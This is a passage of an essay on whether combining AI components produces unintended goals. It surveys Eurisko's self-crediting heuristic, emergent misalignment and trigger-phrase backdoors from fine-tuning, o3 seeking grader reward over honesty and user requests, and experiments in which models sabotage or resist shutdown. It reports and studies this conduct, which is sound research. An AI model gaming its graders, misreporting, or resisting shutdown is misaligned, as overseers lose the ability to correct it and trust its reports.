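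Nobody assigns Soar's subgoals, but they are a limited kind of instrumental goal. Each exists only to settle a decision about the task above it. When that decision is settled, or anything higher up changes, the architecture ends the subgoal and deletes the working data that only the subgoal needed. If the 1987 version got stuck on its top goal, it stopped by default. Soar's rules affect these goals indirectly, since a subgoal appears when the rules can't settle a decision and ends when they can. But the architecture creates and ends the goals, so Laird and colleagues say these operations are "not objects of volition for Soar".

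This arrangement prevents a subgoal from lasting after it is no longer needed, but it doesn't limit what Soar can do while the subgoal lasts. A Soar agent with the top goal of delivering parcels and rules about an off switch might still choose to disable the switch as a step in its task. In 1987 that possibility was remote, because Soar's builders still listed interaction with an external environment among its missing features. Soar has since controlled real robots. As Laird describes the current version, working memory has no predefined structure for goals, so a programmer's rule can put a goal there without an impasse. The automatic clean-up applies only to the subgoals that impasses create.

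### Purpose without a planner

In the 1980s, a group at MIT built robots that seemed to have purposes even though none of their parts did. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) reviews a family of these robots. They used the subsumption architecture, which Brooks had introduced in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). Each robot's control program consists of layers that each connect sensors to motors and produce some behaviour independently. A higher layer can briefly override signals in a lower one, but the lower one keeps working.

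The first of these robots, Allen, had one layer that moved it away from obstacles, another that sent it in a new random direction about every ten seconds, and a third that steered it toward distant places it detected by sonar. The team could add a layer without rewriting the earlier ones. A six-legged robot called Genghis could at first only stand, then walk, then cope with rough ground and finally follow people. Its builders added each ability without having to alter the existing network.

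The robot Herbert wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Its behaviour modules sent one another no messages. One module drove the robot until its arm was in front of a can. The arm modules didn't receive this information, but began to move the arm when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can there, Herbert grasped it and drew back its arm as if it had found the can itself. The modules affected one another through the outside world, so a wiring diagram would have shown few of the connections between them.

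Squirt, a robot weighing about 50 grams, drove in a spiral until it found a dark place and then stopped. If it detected a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, it drove towards where the noise had come from and looked for darkness again. An observer would naturally say that Squirt wanted to hide near activity. Brooks's key point about all the robots is that their "seemingly goal-directed behavior" came from simpler behaviours without goals.

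Squirt only seemed to want to hide. Its whole program took up 1,300 bytes, and its builders could predict its movements from the rules, so ascribing a wish to hide would not have helped them predict anything more. Squirt also didn't adjust its behaviour to the effects of its actions. If someone had put a trap in every dark corner, it would have kept driving into them. Squirt therefore fails both Dennett's test of prediction and the test that Kenton and colleagues use to identify agents.

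Toto came closer to having a goal because it pursued a destination flexibly, although a person chose the destination. It built a map in which each landmark was a small active process linked to its neighbours. When a person pressed a button to select a landmark, a signal spread from it through the links and guided the robot there. No part of the program contained the whole route, and Toto could find its place on the map again after getting lost.

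The builders of these robots designed the layers to produce the behaviour they got. The robots are therefore good evidence that simple parts can produce purposeful behaviour, but poor evidence about whether they can produce purposes the builders did not want. Brooks acknowledged that there was no guarantee in advance that such combinations would work, and he listed getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate as an unsolved problem.

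A group of robots can seem purposeful in the same way. In 2014, Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal published a design in *Science* for robots that build as termites do. A person specifies a structure, and software turns it into rules about where a robot may move and when it may add a brick. Each robot climbs over the growing structure and senses only what is near it. The robots coordinate through the bricks they have laid, so none of them needs to know what the others are doing or how much has been built. The researchers demonstrated the method with three physical robots.

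By Dennett's test, the group of robots has a goal, as a termite colony does, but it is the goal the person specified. The software that produces the robots' rules also guarantees that robots following them will complete the structure, so people can sometimes design collective behaviour in advance.

### A rule that took the credit

Of the six systems, only Eurisko produced something that looks like self-interest. It was a Stanford program for discovering new concepts and heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. According to Lenat's *EURISKO*, the program represented each concept and heuristic as a unit with many labelled slots. The Worth slot held a number rating the unit's value, and the MyCreator slot recorded who or what had made it. Heuristics carried out tasks from agendas ordered by priority. Because heuristics were units too, they could create and alter other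 heuristics.

Eurisko's best-known success came in 1981, when its fleet won a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of warships that then fight one another. Most other entrants had about 20 agile ships, each with an enormous gun. Eurisko had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and lightly armed. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost about 15 ships and sank five, which left it with about 80 ships against about 15.

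Many of Eurisko's ideas were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100 and had no effect. Another ship was almost impossible to hit. If the battle went badly, the player could leave it in front, repair the others behind it and effectively start again. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko designed a very different fleet that succeeded the following year. The organisers hadn't intended these loopholes, but Lenat had asked the program to find ways to win and was content with them.

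He also influenced the results himself. According to a LessWrong article on Eurisko by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, he left the program running overnight and checked it in the morning, sometimes removing errors and unpromising heuristics or adding new ones.

When Eurisko began working on the game Traveller, every MyCreator slot contained the name of its developer, Douglas Lenat. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, published by the Alicia Patterson Foundation, recounts that more and more of these slots later contained the names of heuristics. These records helped the program identify which rules were worth using, but they also made it possible for a useless rule to look valuable.

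One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon had a Worth of 999 out of about 1,000. Eurisko's builders were excited but couldn't see why it was so good. By watching it closely, they found that whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Alex_Altair and colleagues compare such rules to viruses, because the false credit led the program to use them more often. The builders found this hard to prevent because the rules had access to the program's code, including any safeguards. They eventually protected a small part of the code from modification.

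As a single rule, H59 was no more of an agent with a goal than Squirt was. It had no representation of what credit was for and no other way to get it, and it would have kept adding its name even if that had lowered its Worth. But the program as a whole created many rules and used those with a high Worth more, so it tended to favour any rule that raised its own Worth. The builders had difficulty preventing the trick, which suggests that deleting H59 wouldn't have been enough.

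H59 is a problem for Drexler's argument that developers select for usefulness. Worth was supposed to measure usefulness, but H59 had almost the highest possible Worth while doing nothing for any user. Inspecting the original modules would not have revealed H59, because the program created it while running. But this was self-serving behaviour by one part, and there was no sign that Eurisko as a whole had a drive to keep running or gain resources.

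Other attempts by Eurisko to modify itself were simply destructive. Lenat had represented the program's control procedure as units so that Eurisko could improve them, but its changes to that procedure always caused bugs. When it studied the programming language Lisp, it discovered atoms, the language's basic indivisible objects, and began overwriting parts of them that the system relied on. This damage was a side effect of experiments, and it made the program less able to do anything.

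### A crash that no program was trying to cause

Interacting programs can do far more damage than this without having anything like a goal. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points below its opening level and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. Some shares briefly sold for a cent each, and others for $100,000.

US regulators published their explanation that September. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the stock market, worth about $4.1 billion in total. It used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, without regard to price or time. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders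 traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. An automatic five-second pause in trading then gave buyers time to return, and the futures price began to recover.

Selling 9% of the volume is a cautious rule if high volume means many willing buyers. On that afternoon, it often meant that a few programs were trading the same contracts among themselves. In terms of contracts between modules, the selling program relied on an assumption about its surroundings that other programs had made false.

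The trading programs stopped driving the price down once the pause broke the feedback, and the market recovered. A system with the goal of making the market fall would have kept selling. The regulators' account is incomplete. US authorities later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, who admitted placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and researchers still disagree about how much he and the selling program each contributed. Whoever was more to blame, the crash could have happened without any of the trading programs aiming for it. A builder who watches only for signs that a system has goals may therefore miss this kind of danger.

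### How much does this record prove?

Joining parts in these six systems repeatedly produced abilities that no part had. It rarely produced self-serving behaviour, and the only clear example was local. None of the systems as a whole acquired a lasting drive. A defender of modular AI could argue from these cases that there is no reason to expect anything different from a general AI.

One reason is that most of the systems couldn't have acquired such a drive even if the theory of instrumental goals is correct. The system in the parcel example disabled its off switch only because it could represent the switch, act on it, and gain something by staying on. The older systems had little access to the facts that such a choice depends on.

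| System | What it could represent | When its task ended |
|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | Possible interpretations of one sentence | When STOP ended the run |
| AlphaGo | Positions on a Go board | At the end of the game |
| Soar in 1987 | The current problem and its own undecided choices | When it solved the problem or got stuck |
| The MIT robots | Sensor readings and, in Toto, a map of landmarks | No fixed end |
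| The termite robots | The planned structure and whatever was nearby | When the structure was complete |
| Eurisko | Its concepts, its heuristics and some of its own code | No fixed end |

Suppose we compare a risky hypothesis, that general AI made of modules tends to develop lasting drives, with a safe hypothesis, that it doesn't. The rule for updating on evidence is

new odds of risky to safe = old odds × P(evidence | risky) / P(evidence | safe)

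AlphaGo showed no drive to stay switched on. It couldn't represent being switched off, so this result was nearly certain whether or not a general AI built from narrow components would develop dangerous goals. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the odds stay where they were. A thousand more Go programs would make no difference. The MIT robots don't change the odds either, because although they acted in the real world with no fixed end to their activity, they also had no representation of a switch.

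None of the six systems was broad. Soar came closest in ambition, but its builders tested it on one limited task at a time and supplied the knowledge for each. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply to the MIT approach, Kirsh (1991) accepted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning or thought, but argued that going much further requires concepts and representations. If he was right, the robots were harmless partly because they lacked the representations they would have needed to plan around a shutdown, and a general system would need those representations too.

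The record also depends on what the builders noticed. They measured errors, ratings and solved puzzles, not tendencies to gain influence. H59 was noticed because its Worth score was suspiciously high. A heuristic that took a little credit from many others and ended up with an ordinary Worth score might have survived unnoticed.

The cases do count heavily against the idea that a will appears once someone connects enough clever parts. If joining parts produced a lasting drive half the time, the chance of seeing none in six independent systems would be 1 in 64. If it did so only 10% of the time, the chance would be 53%, so six cases alone can't rule out a rare effect. But engineers have also connected vast numbers of ordinary programs, including telephone features that often interfered with one another, and the resulting faults were not drives. Since combining parts is not enough by itself,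 anyone who expects a modular AI to develop a will has to say what else is needed, such as a lasting objective, knowledge of its own situation, or the power to change whatever determines its survival.

Soar could reason about its own decisions, but its rules couldn't alter the procedure that made them. Eurisko's rules had a limited ability to do this, because they could alter the records that determined how much the program used each rule. That is where self-serving behaviour appeared. One example can't establish a general law, but it makes a long record of harmless systems less reassuring for a builder whose modules can edit their own memory, instructions or scores.

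## Would the parts stay narrow?

Hearsay-II's word module could only propose words, and AlphaGo's value network could only judge Go positions. The builders of a general AI may have good reasons to choose parts that can do much more. For example, a planner that also understands customers' emails will probably make better plans. Training could also give a module with one job abilities or motives unrelated to that job.

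### What would a single agent be worth?

Drexler argues that self-modifying general agents "offer no compelling value". People value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. Customers need a way to get new services, and a pool of services that develop other services can provide that. In his view, a company with such a pool has no practical reason to build a single agent that contains everything, which would be harder and riskier. He expects curiosity and old ambitions to make some people want one anyway, but he doesn't think economic or military competition requires building one.

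He also gives engineering reasons for keeping the parts separate. The developers of a structured system can test a vision module separately and reuse it elsewhere. They can limit each part's information and memory, and have independently built parts check one another. A single opaque system would have to recreate the divisions between tasks internally, where nobody could inspect them.

Drexler thinks that stronger optimisation for a task with limited time and resources makes a component less ambitious, because any computation spent on something else is wasted. Optimised components, he writes, will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". That is plausible for computing time, but it doesn't mean developers will train a separate specialist for each job. If somebody has already paid to train a broad model, adapting it may cost less than training a narrow one from scratch.

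### Do complex tasks divide cleanly?

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, thought that Drexler's services faced a trade-off. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

His example was the post he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading and which changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide that understanding between several services, or how a service that had it would pass it on to another that wrote essays.

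Ngo objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it communicates with the others, not to modules as such. He expects systems that learn their own internal divisions to perform better. In the warehouse, for instance, the perception module might report a dangerously leaning stack only as "12 boxes". A system trained end to end, from camera images to forklift movements, could learn to slow down near leaning stacks even if nobody had thought about the angle. Engineers could add the angle to the module's reports, but only once they knew it mattered.

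The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah based a similar forecast on the history of machine learning. Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes him as saying that end-to-end training had beaten structured approaches in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be doing so in robotics. Shah still expected AI services to arrive before a single general agent, because structured approaches need less computing power and tend to be available sooner. But he expected the agent to do better at most tasks once someone could build it.

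Merging parts that do quite different jobs may also be more efficient. Ngo points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so one system with those faculties may need fewer resources than many services that each need their own version. Somebody also has to combine the services whenever a new task comes up. Ngo suspects that an overseer trained to do this would need to understand the world broadly and carry out plans over long periods. It could then use the other modules to pursue goals of its own. He guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into services as well, in which case they disagree about whether a divided overseer could compete with an undivided one.

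### Why firms don't all merge

Hanson, an economist, thinks these critics overestimate the advantages of size. Most scholars today don't think that even unregulated firms would grow into the few giants Marx and Engels expected, though many people found that prediction convincing. Economists call the question "make versus buy". A firm tends to do a job itself if the job needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or if it is hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

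By the same reasoning, AI modules should merge where nobody can specify a good interface and stay separate elsewhere. Hanson adds that beginners regularly underestimate how hard it is to build large software without much structure. Even the best machine learning systems of the time had a lot of structure, and he expected broader systems to need more.

The comparison gives good reason to doubt that one system will do everything, but little reason to expect the parts to be narrow. A bakery that outsources its bookkeeping gets a bookkeeper who could also drive a van or negotiate a lease. Small firms are made up of people with general intelligence, and an economy of AI services could likewise consist of many separate parts that are all broad, in which case Hanson and Ngo could both be right.

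### Is there a part that holds the whole problem?

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, replied to Drexler that if developers split an AI system into services, either none of the services captures the core of intelligence and the collection is too weak to matter, or one does and that service contains the whole alignment problem.

The dilemma assumes that general intelligence has a core that must be in one part. The parcel-delivery loop is a small counterexample for planning, because connecting three parts that couldn't plan produced a system that could. But the loop also disabled its off switch, so it doesn't help the modular view much. Spreading an ability over several parts may only move the problem from one part to the whole system.

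Drexler could accept the second possibility without giving up his model, because he describes the parts as "differentiated (but not necessarily narrow)". He wants to limit each part's task. The question is then whether people can keep a very capable part to its task. Contracts and automatic checkers could help, but only as far as someone can write down what the task allows.

### The price of human checks

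Drexler's design also relies on people to approve how a large goal is divided up. In a 2019 review that Hanson quotes, Peter McCluskey considered a request to cure cancer. Drexler would want people, with a lot of help from AI, to divide this into narrower goals and reject any they couldn't evaluate. McCluskey guessed that a cure would take hours to months longer this way than with a single agent. He hadn't found a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, but he thought the cancer example came close enough to be "unsettling".

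McCluskey also uses a pizza company to show how checking gets harder with size. If he owned one with a few hundred employees, he could still decide every policy himself, though this would take up most of his attention. With thousands of employees, he would have to give managers general aims, such as balancing taste against health. To expand further, he would invest in many companies and reward them mostly for profit. He would never decide to create an organisation with broad goals, but he would end up with one because he couldn't check everything.

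The writer Gwern Branwen makes a more confident version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI in his sense only answers questions or makes predictions, and people decide what to do with the results. He argues that agents will replace tools because people slow the process down. His argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only one step gets faster:

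speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original time that the human step takes, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. If people account for half of the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed.

Suppose the warehouse planner takes 50 minutes to produce a plan and the manager takes ten to approve it. If the planner becomes a hundred times faster, it takes half a minute, and the manager's check takes up 95% of the total time. An owner who hardly noticed the check before now has a strong reason to drop it, even though it still takes ten minutes.

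People can make the results worse as well as slower. Gwern describes advanced chess, in which teams of people and programs compete. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they handed over most of the play and picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the people on the other side made mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. But chess has a fixed measure of success that the program already uses. The warehouse manager may reject a plan because it would upset a supplier or exhaust the drivers, and the program's score may include neither.

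Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which part of an image to examine will learn and reason better. He offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. It also uses "action" in a very broad sense. Choosing which part of an image to examine doesn't give a network the ability to order goods, so a developer could get most of these benefits without letting the system act on the world.

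Acting fast doesn't always require broad goals either. McCluskey discusses high-frequency trading, where people are too slow to approve each trade. He suggests doing all the learning and strategy beforehand, with people involved, and then running a fast program that only reacts to patterns in numbers. This works when the patterns stay useful long enough for people to review the next version. A warehouse assistant that has to deal with strikes, storms and new products would be harder to prepare in advance, and customers will most want to hand over decisions to this kind of system.

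### When a specialist is cheaper

But there is also an economic argument that the parts would stay narrow. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general AI may first appear as a patchwork, meaning a network of agents that together can do most of what people do, although no single agent can. For most tasks, the most capable model costs more than its extra quality is worth, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for routers, which are programs that send each task to a suitable agent.

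Their example is a financial report that none of the agents involved can produce alone. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find company filings and market news, a third to extract revenue and income from them, and a fourth to run code that analyses the trends. The coordinator then writes the summary.

Prices determine how far this specialisation goes. Suppose a specialist handles a share a of tasks well enough, at a cost of c per attempt, and a general model that costs C takes over whenever the specialist fails. If the router can recognise failures at no cost, the average cost per task is

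c + (1 − a)C

Trying a specialist first and sending only its failures to a general model saves money when the specialist's price per task is less than the general model's price multiplied by the specialist's success rate. If the specialist costs 1p per task and succeeds on 80% of tasks, while the general model costs 10p, using both costs an average of 3p per task instead of 10p. But if the general model's price falls to 1.2p, using both costs 1.24p, and the owner would save money by dropping the specialist.

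Tomašev and colleagues expect specialist models to stay slightly cheaper than general models, even if general models become much cheaper. That saving may not cover the owner's added cost of finding failures and maintaining several models. Even in the example where specialisation saves most, the general model still handles the hardest fifth of the work.

Shared protocols also make a patchwork of agents easier to assemble, because they let agents find and call one another's tools. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a better coordinating program could make the network's abilities grow suddenly, perhaps without anyone noticing at first. They think such a group might even have motives distinct from its members' motives, though their economic argument doesn't depend on this.

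The specialists in this account need not be narrow models. Tomašev and colleagues say that agents may be copies of a single base model, and that much of their specialisation comes from the tools and surrounding code. An agent specialised by its tools can quickly be given different ones, and it keeps everything the base model learned.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Compound AI systems are now common, but their central part is usually a broadly trained language model. In the 40 open-source agent systems described earlier, the models often influenced which code ran next, a role much like that of Ngo's overseer.

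| Forecast | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coordinated services will supply broad ability (Drexler) | Partly right, but one broad model usually does much of the coordinating |
| Self-modifying general agents will offer little extra value (Drexler) | Unsettled, because most agents on sale do tasks that users set, which his model allows |
| End-to-end training will beat structured designs (Shah) | Largely right about the central model, though developers surround it with tools, search and program code |
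| Services that need the same faculties will merge (Ngo) | Right for translation, programming, planning and much else |
| AI won't become one huge lump (Hanson) | Right so far, since products combine many parts and several companies sell competing models |
| Users will prefer agents to tools (Gwern) | Largely right, though people still approve many important actions |
| One part will hold the whole problem (Soares) | Right about where most of the ability is, but unsettled about the danger |

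In his 2023 review, Drexler thought his model still fitted the situation quite well, even though language models had surprised him. He conceded that they significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that putting every ability into a single agent would be more complex than connecting services. He also drew a more hopeful lesson, that general ability could make specialisation easier, because developers could adapt a general model to a focused role through further training or a prompt. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable or safer.

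One of Drexler's reasons for optimism has since weakened. Language models had learned a great deal about the world from text, with little trial and error, so he thought developers could avoid extensive reinforcement learning across many human-like tasks. He considered such training more hazardous than gradual learning on particular tasks. Three years later, Højmark and colleagues wrote that the leading laboratories were massively scaling up reinforcement learning. The general model that a warehouse company buys may therefore have had a lot of the training Drexler hoped to avoid before anyone adapts it to warehouses.

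### Narrow training with broad effects

Adapting a model to a particular job usually involves fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of that job. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside that job.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant writes code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Then they asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. In some, it said that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions.

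Betley and colleagues also kept the flawed code but had the users explain that they needed insecure code for a computer security class. Fine-tuning on this version did not produce the misaligned answers, so the code alone wasn't enough to cause them. The misaligned model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user dangerous code. In another version, the examples contained flawed code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The resulting model gave misaligned answers almost exclusively when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could easily have approved the model.

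Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, so these results don't suggest that every narrow job makes a model misaligned. The misaligned answers were also mostly statements, not long-running attempts to do harm. But the experiment suggests that a part's job description can be a poor guide to how it will behave. If the warehouse company fine-tuned its language module on records of staff hiding delays from customers, it would expect the module to hide delays, but the module might also become less honest with the owner.

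Narrow training can also give a narrow system the wrong aim. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. They also mention a program for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. Neither program could do much else, so the mistakes were limited, but good training results had hidden both of them.

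Brown and Young (2026) studied such mistakes more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Features that stood out to an agent drove what it pursued in the new environments. A buyer may therefore learn more about a part's likely aims from its training history than from its final job.

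### Which behaviours does training strengthen?

A training process doesn't strengthen only the behaviour that its designers had in mind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a model attempts the same task several times and the training strengthens the attempts that score better than the others. In each batch of training, a behaviour gains weight according to

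gain = κη × π × Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is its average advantage over the other attempts, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. With equal advantages, a behaviour that appears in 20% of attempts gains weight twenty times as fast as one that appears in 1%. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the developers wanted the behaviour.

The model's developers found that its behaviour before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to its behaviour afterwards, but that behaviours relevant to alignment could become much more or less common. Their predictions improved when they combined how common a behaviour was at the start with how much the reward favoured it. For a modular system, approving a base model therefore isn't enough. If the company then trains the model to increase deliveries, a rare habit of overstating progress could become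 common if it raises the score.

Seeking reward is one of the behaviours that training might strengthen. In the o3 experiment, Højmark and colleagues measured how often the model broke a promise of honesty in order to finish its task:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
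| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so an ordinary honesty test might have made it look like an improvement. The models sometimes reasoned about grading even without invented documents. In a transcript the researchers picked as a striking example, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user's request and aimed for the grader's reward.

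These versions of o3 had no safety training, and vigji didn't find the effect in Olmo 3, so the rates don't apply to every model a company might buy. Højmark and colleagues also say that reward-seeking depends on the situation. The same model might try to satisfy the user in an ordinary conversation and reason about graders on a task that resembles its training. A module that did well as a chatbot could therefore behave differently as a planner. Their definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches a system in use, so a planner in a modular system might come to seek the approval of the module that checks its plans.

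### Why variety matters

The training that makes a model useful in many roles may also make it more likely to seek reward. Apollo Research published a framework for reinforcement learning in December 2026, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is working out what the grader rewards, as the toy model in *Physics of RL* had already suggested.

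Suppose developers divide a fixed amount of training equally among 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets stronger during 1% of the training, while a strategy that works in all of them gets stronger throughout. If both are equally common at first and the general strategy's advantage per attempt is a tenth as large, it still gains ten times as much in total. With a single environment, the trick would gain ten times as much.

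Some general strategies are good, such as reading instructions carefully and checking one's work. These are useful in every environment, so variety should strengthen them too. The danger comes from graders that reward something other than what the developers want, because a model that aims for what the grader rewards then has an advantage over one that aims for what the developers intended. Graders that match the developers' intentions more closely would reduce that advantage.

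A company that wants to avoid this pressure can realistically train some of its modules on a single task, such as counting boxes in camera images or forecasting sales. This is much less realistic for the language module or the planner, which have to handle requests that nobody foresaw. If the company buys a "warehouse planning specialist" instead, the seller may well have made it by fine-tuning a general model, and it would still contain everything that model learned.

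So the system will probably have narrow parts at its edges and a broad part directing them. The company can still limit the broad part's inputs, memory and actions, as Drexler recommends. But those limits are settings in the surrounding software, and an owner impatient for better deliveries could remove most of them in an afternoon.

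## Do today's combined systems pursue goals nobody gave them?

If the warehouse assistant began hiding late deliveries from its owner, that alone wouldn't show that connecting the parts had created a goal. The owner may have told the assistant to minimise complaints, or the language model that directs it may have learned in training that good news earns a higher score. The behaviour is evidence about modular AI only if someone can work out where the unwanted goal came from.

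There are four main possibilities, and each suggests a way to check:

| Where the end may have come from | What to change while keeping the rest the same |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Reword the instructions |
| The central model's training | Put in a differently trained model, or give the same situation to the model on its own |
| The loop of memory and tools | Erase what the system has stored and start again |
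| Interaction between systems | Disconnect the other systems, or replace them with recordings |

If the goal came from the prompt, a person asked for it, even if carelessly. If it came from training, one of the parts had it before anyone connected it to the others. Only a goal that arises in the loop or in the interaction supports the claim that combining parts creates goals.

The check needs some care because behaviour usually has several causes. Disconnecting an assistant's email account would stop it from sending misleading emails whatever the origin of the behaviour, so the result wouldn't explain why the assistant sent them.

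### What a loop adds to a model

A language model takes in text, produces text and keeps nothing afterwards. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, calls such models inherently stateless and says the first memory modules arose from the need for consistency over long tasks. The model also can't do anything outside the text. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model asked to send an email produces only a request, and a program with access to the account has to send it.

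In an agent product, that program runs a loop:

1. The program gathers the instructions, any relevant notes from memory and a record of the work so far.
2. It sends all of this to the model.
3. The model asks to use a tool or reports that it has finished.
4. If the model asked for a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the record and returns to step 1.

The model retains nothing between calls, but the record lets the five-hundredth call continue what the first one began. Notes in memory can last longer, so an assistant can return next week to a plan it made today. *From Storage to Experience* adds that agents often choose steps that make sense on their own but lead away from the overall objective, and that storing the objective explicitly in memory reduces this.

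So combining components lets a goal last, even if it doesn't create the goal. In a system like this, the goal is stored partly as text in a file. The owner can read that text, whereas a goal inside a neural network is much harder to read. But anything that can write to the file can change the goal, and in many products that includes the agent.

### When finishing the task means staying on

A persistent task can conflict with an order to stop. In 2025, the organisation Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the fuller version of this experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a notice that running the command again would start a script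 to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. *The Law of Stop* reports that, unexpectedly, models resisted more often when the command was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

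Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models simply couldn't tell which order took priority. The lab's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from July 2025, repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro under a stricter standard, which counted any response except immediately running the command as a failure.

| What the instructions said | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
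| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a notice appears | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after the maths is finished | 100% |

Each row covers 1,000 attempts. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions. When Gemini failed to comply despite an advance warning, its reasoning included statements that it needed to complete the task or at least save its progress. The reasoning also often included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

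The last row matches the parcel example, in which disabling the switch no longer helped once the van had delivered the tenth parcel. A system with an urge to survive would still have had a reason to resist shutdown then.

A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. The reader argued that the models did recognise that a shutdown would interfere with their task but gave priority to explicit instructions, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. A team member replied that the experiment showed at most narrow instrumental reasoning, about one task in one situation, and not a general tendency to avoid shutdown. The reader answered that the narrow kind was already the concern, because a system that thinks harder will find that the same reasoning applies to many more tasks.

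The two sides disagree about how serious the behaviour is, but they largely agree about its origin. Both accept that the maths task in the prompt gave the models their reason to stay switched on. Training presumably explains why different models responded so differently to the same prompt. The parcel system needed three modules and a loop to arrive at such a plan, whereas a language model can think of options, predict their results and choose one in a single reply. Connecting it to a command line mainly lets it carry out the choice.

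#### Testing the next reply

An experiment from October 2026 comes close to testing the model on its own. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of agents at work, cut each one short, added a request to stop and collected a model's next reply. That model hadn't necessarily produced the earlier work. For tasks from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, no program carried out the commands in its reply.

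The models could ask for a signature check to confirm that a request to stop came from their trusted operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, they failed to stop 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The two benchmarks had no running loop, so a loop can't have caused the failures there.

Biyani and colleagues also tested the models without a signature check, and separately hid stop requests in files and query results that the models read during a task. On Terminal-Bench, the results were:

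| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed hidden requests, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
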